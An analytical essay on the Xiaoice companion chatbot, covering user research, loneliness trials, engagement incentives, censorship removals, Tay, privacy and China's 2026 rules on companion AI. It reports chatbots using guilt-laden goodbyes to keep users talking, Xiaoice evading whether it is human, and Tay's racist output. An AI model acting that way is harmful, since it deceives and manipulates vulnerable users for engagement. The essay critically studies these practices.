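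Li told Chen that users commonly suspected a real person was behind Xiaoice, and offered this as evidence of how well it imitated one. In their paper, Li, Zhou and their colleagues say that designers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine.

According to GeekWire, the New York Times reporter John Markoff said at a conference in 2015 that 25% of users had told Xiaoice "I love you". Some of them meant it, but others were probably joking or wanted to see what it would answer, and the figure doesn't show how many were sincere.

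### Who the users were

Li told Sixth Tone that about 75% of Xiaoice's Chinese users were male and that users were young on average, though around 15% were elderly. Li said most users lived in the less developed small towns and villages that Chinese businesses call "sinking markets", but did not say how the company knew this.

Chen describes thousands of young women who discussed their virtual boyfriends on fan forums. Women could still be only a quarter of users, since a quarter of 150 million Chinese users would be more than 37 million women. Melissa, a professional in Beijing, fits the profile much less well than Ming does.

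Microsoft made Xiaoice a teenage girl because most users with a "desired", polite persona were young and female. If Li's figure applied to the same people, women were a quarter of users but more than half of the polite ones, so a woman was at least three times as likely as a man to be counted as polite. But Li was speaking years later, and the paper doesn't say that all the conversations it analysed were with Xiaoice.

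Wang and Li both reported that people used Xiaoice most around midnight, and took this as a sign of loneliness. Many young people are on their phones at that hour anyway, so the pattern would be stronger evidence of loneliness if Microsoft had compared it with use of an ordinary messaging or video app.

### Surveys of users

Academic research on Xiaoice's own users is scarce. In *Social Chatbot* (2024), Ali, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 366 Chinese university students who had used Xiaoice. Students who were more anxious about social interaction were more likely to chat with it compulsively. Fear of being judged badly and fear of rejection statistically accounted for part of this link.

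Ali and colleagues write that social anxiety "increases" compulsive chatting. That is plausible, because a chatbot is a safe partner for someone who fears rejection. But their data would look similar if students who spent their evenings with Xiaoice got less practice with people and became more socially anxious. Another factor, such as a recent move to a new city, could also cause both. University students are also a poor sample of users who, by Li's account, mostly came from small towns and included many elderly people.

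The Chinese research has other gaps. Han, Zhang and Dou interviewed specialists about how Xiaoice's personality worked, but did not interview users about its effects on them. Wu, Geng and Zhou (2025), in *从准社交互动到依恋* ("From Para-social Interaction to Attachment"), reviewed about twenty years of research on emotional ties with AI. They found that the samples were heavily skewed towards young people and that studies had followed participants only briefly.

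For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social app. It first appealed to them because it was always available and did not judge them. Yang said something similar about Xiaoice in 2015. But they were disappointed when it forgot things, and when it confessed its love and used pet names almost at once, because they expected a relationship to develop gradually.

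Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were more informative. This counts against a simple rule that more chatting means more loneliness, or less. But the survey measured users at only one point in time, and if a companion comforted half of its users and isolated the other half, the average effect could also be near zero.

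### Trials of later chatbots

There appears to be no published controlled trial, in English or Chinese, of Xiaoice's effect on loneliness or mood. The closest evidence comes from other systems, most of them built on large language models.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported several experiments in a 2024 working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people's loneliness fell when they used a companion for a week. The effect depended especially on whether they felt heard.

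People who told Xiaoice about a bad day could also feel heard, as Melissa evidently did. But feeling heard usually requires replies that fit what the person has just said, and Google's judges found fewer than half of Xiaoice's replies sensible. A typical chat with Xiaoice therefore probably helped less than one with a newer companion, although people who used it for years may have benefited more than the average user. The experiments lasted a week at most, so they can't show whether the relief would continue or how longer use would affect the rest of someone's social life.

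Two studies resemble Xiaoice's situation more closely. One, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025), reports that severely lonely college students in China who used Replika had larger falls in loneliness after one, three and five months than those who relied on standard psychological support. They also became less socially anxious and more confident with people. If the chatbot had replaced human contact, one would expect the opposite. The study's setting and length make this the most encouraging result for Xiaoice. Still, the students knew whether they were using a chatbot and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

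*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (2025) tested Luda Lee, a Korean chatbot presented as a 22-year-old female student. Like Xiaoice, it was meant to be a friend rather than to provide care. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers concluded that such chatbots may ease loneliness and social anxiety. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that participants were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot. People often volunteer for this kind of study when they feel particularly lonely, and some would have improved anyway. The researchers also removed the app's paid gifts and minigames, so participants used a less commercial product than ordinary users did.

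The largest of these trials, which researchers from OpenAI and MIT published in 2025, had less encouraging results. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

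The trial is better known for its finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But daily use was not randomised. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and using it for five minutes a day is very different from Liu's nights with Xiaoice. The finding is still a reason for caution about Microsoft's reasoning. Heavy use went with worse outcomes, so long conversations alone are not evidence that a chatbot is meeting someone's needs.

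In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues also examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. They found that roughly four in ten of the chatbots' replies put emotional pressure on users, such as by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

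Xiaoice's "But I am not sleepy yet" and its message telling Liu that it was worried resemble such replies but are milder. They could have arisen without anyone at Microsoft planning them, because its judges gave the lowest rating to replies that were likely to end a conversation, as a plain "good night" is. But when the user in the Ashin conversation said he was going to bed, Xiaoice told him to go ahead. The experiments show that a reluctant goodbye can keep people talking without pleasing them, but they do not show how often Xiaoice's goodbyes had that effect.

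### Dependence and benefit

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that engagement and wellbeing can conflict in the companion chatbot business, which they call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Lonely people come to a companion for relief, while its developer earns more the longer and more often they use it. A useful product serves both up to a point, but beyond that the developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to cure.

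They describe three ways this can harm people. Constant affirmation can make users rely on the companion to manage their feelings. The relationship is one-sided, since only the user can be hurt and the company can alter the companion at will. Finally, easy conversation with a machine can replace human relationships, so that people lose the skills those relationships require.

Muldoon and Parke mention Xiaoice only once, as an example of a chatbot designed to look like a young woman, and some parts of their argument fit it better than others. Xiaoice teased and scolded its users, so it was less relentlessly affirming than many newer companions. Their point about one-sided control fits very well, as the fan group's complaints show. The company also had a commercial incentive, although users paid nothing to chat. Sixth Tone reports that users' conversations improved the technology, which helped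 the company win contracts worth more than 100 million yuan.

*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory and doesn't supply the evidence that its argument about replacing people needs. Muldoon and Parke accept that these dynamics don't affect every user. The OpenAI and MIT trial can't settle the matter, because it tested a general-purpose model, and they exclude such models, whose makers have different incentives. The Chinese Replika study is evidence against their argument. The trial of an AI designed to seek a relationship is more favourable to it, since users remained attached to the AI even as they found it less appealing.

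Microsoft's own researchers, Zhou and colleagues, warn that Xiaoice's "perfect" personality could give users unrealistic expectations, and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. They write that Xiaoice can never replace a human companion and should help people connect with one another.

The best reply to Muldoon and Parke is that harm and benefit depend on what someone would otherwise be doing. Orbiter had nobody else to talk to, so Xiaoice had few friendships to displace. Liu similarly dismissed privacy concerns, saying that such problems "mean nothing" to lonely people and that happy people could solve them. Specialist mental health care in China is also badly under-resourced, as Chen notes, and many users lived in places that probably had less of it than Beijing.

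This reply has limits. Chen Jing, a digital humanities scholar at Nanjing University, told Sixth Tone that vulnerable people probably won't be aware of the risks of sharing everything with Xiaoice. Someone with few friends now might also make some later, and an undemanding companion could reduce the incentive to try. Li told Chen that having Xiaoice was always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling. That may be true for someone who can't sleep.

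Li saw the company's virtual partners as a "rebound", a support for people who were still looking for a human partner. Some users fit this description. Ming was lifting weights and reading books on how to attract women, and the man in Microsoft's two-month example talked to Xiaoice almost every day and still told a woman how he felt. Orbiter did not fit it, since he hoped Xiaoice would one day be able to hold his hand and look at the stars with him.

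A company that measures success by how long people talk also gains nothing when a user finds a partner and leaves. Xiaoice's operators could have used its chat logs to estimate how often that happened, because people who told Xiaoice about their break-ups would probably have told it about new relationships too. Neither Microsoft nor the Xiaoice company appears to have published a figure.

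## Failures, safeguards and regulation

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging apps WeChat and QQ, has reportedly removed Xiaoice from one or the other three times. The first time was in 2014, when it removed Xiaoice from WeChat within days of the launch. The second was around the start of August 2017, when it removed Xiaoice from QQ, which then had more than 800 million users.

Shortly before it disappeared from QQ, Xiaoice told a user that its "China dream" was to go to America. The Chinese Dream is President Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival, so the reply read as a political joke. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the Financial Times took the remark from screen grabs posted on another site. Tencent removed another chatbot, BabyQ, in the same week. BabyQ, made by Turing Robot, had told users that it didn't love the Communist Party (Liu, *‘My China Dream is moving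 to the United States’*). The National reported that Tencent confirmed both removals but did not mention what the chatbots had said. The link between the remarks and the removals is therefore an inference, though a strong one, since two chatbots from different makers disappeared in the same week after making the same kind of remark.

Microsoft added the neural response generator that same month, so Xiaoice most likely retrieved the sentence from its database, and somebody on the Chinese internet had probably written it first. The sentence suited Xiaoice's cheeky character, and a check for swearing or personal details would not have caught it. It would have been harmless as an answer to a question about holidays. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, writing that even a plain "Yes" from Xiaoice could cause offence in some contexts.

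There is less evidence about the third removal, from WeChat in the summer of 2019. Harin (2019) reported in *To Tighten Online Speech Censorship, WeChat Bans Microsoft’s Chinese Chatbot* that Tencent had banned Xiaoice for breaking a rule on public accounts, and RADII's *Tech Chatter* also reported the suspension. Li Di would not discuss it with Sixth Tone. Sixth Tone's article mentions a user who complained that Xiaoice kept sending photos of scantily clad women, but does not connect the complaint to a particular removal.

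The removals are evidence of what Tencent and China's regulators would not tolerate, not of what hurt users. A joke about emigrating did no obvious harm. Xiaoice broke no rule that a platform was likely to enforce when it told someone miserable after a break-up that people who can't get over the past have no future.

Li said on the podcast Story FM that the team had responded by building "an enormous filter system", which kept Xiaoice away from certain subjects, especially sex and politics. The filter made Xiaoice "dumber" and upset its fans, some of whom had valued those subjects. Liu Taolei, the teenager with brittle bone disease, used to discuss politics with Xiaoice, and Ming Xuan said its sexual messages had given him confidence.

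Shen Hong, a systems scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that general ethical guidelines could handle real conversations. Shen asked how Xiaoice should respond to a man who expresses hatred of women after his girlfriend rejects him. Li replied that the company had no comprehensive guidelines on social values, except on crime, and did not want Xiaoice to become a "moral guardian".

That modesty has some merit, since few people would want one company to choose the opinions a chatbot passes on to millions of users. But Xiaoice has to reply to the man somehow, and he may well take warm sympathy as agreement. The company could steer Xiaoice away from politics, so it could also have tried to stop the chatbot from endorsing contempt for women.

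### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Reporters described it as similar to Xiaoice or based on it. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft suspended it. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. A week later it accidentally put Tay back online during testing, then withdrew it again.

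Many of Tay's offensive tweets repeated, word for word, what users had told it to say. Xiaoice, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, normally picked its replies from a filtered store, so users had less direct control over its words. But copying does not explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, apparently without being told to repeat the phrase.

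Tay gave safe, prepared answers on some sensitive topics, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, so a lack of filters doesn't explain the difference between it and Xiaoice either. The audience may have mattered more, because Tay's tweets were public and a single bad one could spread widely. Many of Xiaoice's conversations were private, though it also replied to people publicly on Weibo. Another possible reason is that Xiaoice probably had less political and abusive material to learn from, because Chinese platforms delete a great deal of it. Microsoft has not published a comparison that would show how much each factor contributed.

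Tencent removed Xiaoice from WeChat almost as quickly as Microsoft withdrew Tay. Xiaoice could continue on other platforms because it had offended only WeChat's owner, but Tay had embarrassed Microsoft itself, which replaced it with Zo.

### "Are you human?"

Zhou and colleagues set a rule against confusing users about whether they are talking to a machine. Xiaoice breaks this rule in the first conversation they print, by teasing a new user who asks whether it is human.

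When the user then asks whether Xiaoice is an AI chatbot, the English translation gives its answer as "So what?", but the Chinese (是又怎样) is closer to "So what if I am?". Xiaoice then promises not to treat him coldly, a pun on the "ice" in its name. The reply comes close to an admission, and the user had evidently guessed already.

The paper also discusses Apple's guidelines for its assistant, Siri, under which an artificial being should not present itself as human or let the user believe, "through omission", that it is human. Xiaoice's first answer was an omission of this kind.

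Other examples in the paper are mixed. When a user asks who its father is, Xiaoice replies that it has no parents and will have no children. But when the man in the two-month series tells it not to stay up too late, it says it will play with its phone for a while first. He probably took this as part of the game, but Laura, who spent months believing her virtual boyfriend was a real man, might not have.

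Microsoft could have made honest answers much more reliable with a simple rule that sent "No, I'm a chatbot" whenever someone asked if Xiaoice was human. Its staff already wrote scripts for most skills. Xiaoice seems instead to have handled the question like any other small talk. The ranker learned from ratings that favoured replies likely to keep people talking, so it could easily rank a teasing reply above a plain no.

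### Breaks, bedtimes and distress

Zhou and colleagues' general principle is that users should be in control unless Xiaoice detects that they may harm themselves or someone else. They ask whether this principle should still apply to a user who is cutting herself off from the world by talking only with Xiaoice.

The safeguards they describe deal with a simpler problem, the length of a single conversation. A 30-minute timeout forces people to take short breaks. If someone tries to start a conversation that could last for hours at 2 a.m., Xiaoice can suggest going to bed and trying again in the morning.

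The timeout is hard to reconcile with the record conversation of 29 hours and 33 minutes, reported on the same page. Microsoft may have introduced the limit afterwards. If it was already in place, the user could have taken 59 breaks, which must have been too short to count as the end of a session. At that user's pace of about four turns a minute, 30 minutes allows 120 turns, more than five times Xiaoice's average per conversation, so the limit would have interrupted few ordinary conversations. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often either safeguard took effect, or whether users followed its suggestion.

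Neither would do much about isolation. Someone who talks to nobody but Xiaoice, for 20 minutes six times a day, would never reach the limit. The system would have to examine weeks of use to notice this person. The same pattern would also count as a success by Microsoft's measures if the sessions had plenty of turns.

Li told Sixth Tone that the company's filter also screened for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. After a break-up, for example, Xiaoice would send a user supportive messages over the following days. This could help, but the company does not appear to have published how many people at risk the system found, how many it missed or what happened to them.

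Li also said that this monitoring worked without human intervention, which he presented as a privacy protection. But if the system detected a suicidal user, no person would find out.

### Private conversations and coupons

Zhou and colleagues write that users should always control who gets access to what information. They give the example of a man who missed a promotion. He might tell his friends, but probably not his co-workers, and he is unlikely to want telemarketers to know.

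Microsoft's filter for personal information would catch a name or a telephone number. It might miss "They promoted the boss's nephew instead of me again", which contains neither but describes a situation the writer's colleagues could recognise.

When Xiaoice reused an earlier conversation, it normally sent its own past reply and used the person's message only to find that reply. This limited the exposure of users' messages to others. But the messages also helped to train the neural network, and Zhou and colleagues describe no way for users to keep their conversations out of the database.

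People at Microsoft also read some of the conversations. The paper prints two that it calls "highly personal and sensitive". The tired woman's conversation may already have been public, since her first message begins with "@Xiaoice", as a post on Weibo might, and users had published more than 6 million of their own conversations by August 2015. The two-month series, with sessions numbered up to 71, looks much more like an extract from Microsoft's logs.

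In 2020 Li, who had co-written that paper, told Sixth Tone that nobody inside or outside the company could access records of these interactions. He may have been referring only to the emotional monitoring, or the company may have changed its practice after leaving Microsoft. Li also said the company followed the European Union's data protection rules and stored personal details separately from chat histories. Separate storage makes a leak less damaging, but the system still had to combine the two whenever it used someone's age or job to tailor a reply.

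These assurances do not address the concerns of Chen Jing, the Nanjing University scholar, who also worried about what the company itself would do. Chen told Sixth Tone that users' conversations would become data for business purposes, and that people who grew close to Xiaoice were giving its maker considerable power.

Rinna, the Japanese version, had already used conversations this way to send people grocery coupons. Zhou and colleagues claim that these coupons did better than ordinary advertising, but give no figures. The comparison also favours Rinna, because a person who has just mentioned being hungry is more likely to buy food than someone who happens to see an advertisement.

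The biscuit discount was fairly harmless, and some users were probably glad of it. But a system that can detect when someone is hungry may also be able to detect when they are lonely or have been passed over for promotion, and could use those moments to sell them something. Zhou and colleagues don't say what would prevent this, or whether Rinna told users that its recommendations were advertising.

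### China's rules on human-like AI

China now regulates companion chatbots directly. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering and tools for work or study, unless these involve such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation.

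The Xiaoice of Microsoft's papers predates these rules, so the comparison here concerns its design, not whether anyone broke the law.

| Subject | What a provider must do | Feature of Xiaoice that this would touch |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal; not please users so excessively that they become dependent and their relationships suffer | Using the length of conversations as the main measure of success |
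| Disclosure | Make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, not a person | Teasing a user who asks whether it is human |
| Time | Remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use | The 30-minute timeout, which was stricter |
| Leaving | Stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not carry on the exchange to prevent it | Replies such as "But I am not sleepy yet" |
| Crisis | Help a user who is clearly at risk of suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Distress monitoring that involved no people |
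| Minors | Offer them no virtual partners or relatives; get a parent's consent for other companions if the child is under 14 | A flirtatious character that a 16-year-old could treat as his first love |
| Data | Let users copy and delete their chats; get separate consent before training on sensitive personal ones | Keeping chats as a source of replies and training data |

The rule on dependence is the hardest to apply. A company that measures conversation length could say that its goal is good companionship and that length is only a rough measure of it. Zhou and colleagues said something similar about Xiaoice. A regulator would need to know what the company did when a change made conversations longer but left users worse off.

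Providers must assess the safety of their service when they launch it, and also if it has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that emotional dependence is not a separate category. A provider could therefore complete the assessment without measuring emotional dependence, the problem that the rules are most clearly meant to prevent.

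Other duties are also open to interpretation. The rule on leaving covers requests made through a window, by voice or by keyword, but saying "good night" in a messaging app may not count as such a request. Training a neural network on someone's intimate chats clearly counts as training, but storing them for a search program to find suitable replies may not. Chat histories can't go to third parties without the user's clear consent, unless the law provides otherwise, but a chatbot like Rinna could perhaps comply by choosing the coupon itself and sharing nothing with the shop.

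Providers must collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when users register, and contact that person if a user's life appears to be in danger, which reverses the choice Li described. This requirement could save someone whom an automatic message would not. It could also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot, particularly those who chose it because they did not want their families to know.

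The article of the Measures that prohibits encouraging suicide also prohibits content that harms the nation's security, honour or interests. Xiaoice's joke about America would be a risk for a provider under these rules, as it was on QQ in 2017.

If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000. Because that is a trivial sum for a large technology company, the authorities' power to suspend a service is a much stronger reason to comply.

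### Doubao and Qianwen

The companies behind China's largest AI assistants responded by withdrawing their companion characters. On 4 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba told users of their assistants, Doubao and Qianwen (also known as Qwen), that they would close the features for building and chatting with custom characters on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qianwen about 166 million, though only some of them used the characters. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that people used the characters for language learning and writing as well as virtual romance.

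The Measures did not require companies to remove the characters. The rules allow companions for adults, and even encourage providers to develop services that keep elderly people company. But the companies had to decide for themselves what "continuing emotional interaction" meant, and their assistants could work without the characters, so removing them was probably easier than showing that they were safe.

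The rule against dependence caused the kind of loss that Xiaoice's fans had feared in 2020. Some users were distraught, according to Just Security. They had modelled characters on dead relatives or partners, or had talked to a character every day for two years and thought of it as a lover. They had little more than a week to say goodbye. Some parents of small children were relieved.

Many users could switch to other apps. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that Qianwen closed its service at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before it deleted the data. Maoxiang is built around chatting with characters, so these users moved from a general assistant to a dedicated companion. Operators of other chatbots also reported an influx of users and began to check their identities.

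Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. But its privacy policy of 15 July says only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and a child can register with an adult's phone number or identity number.
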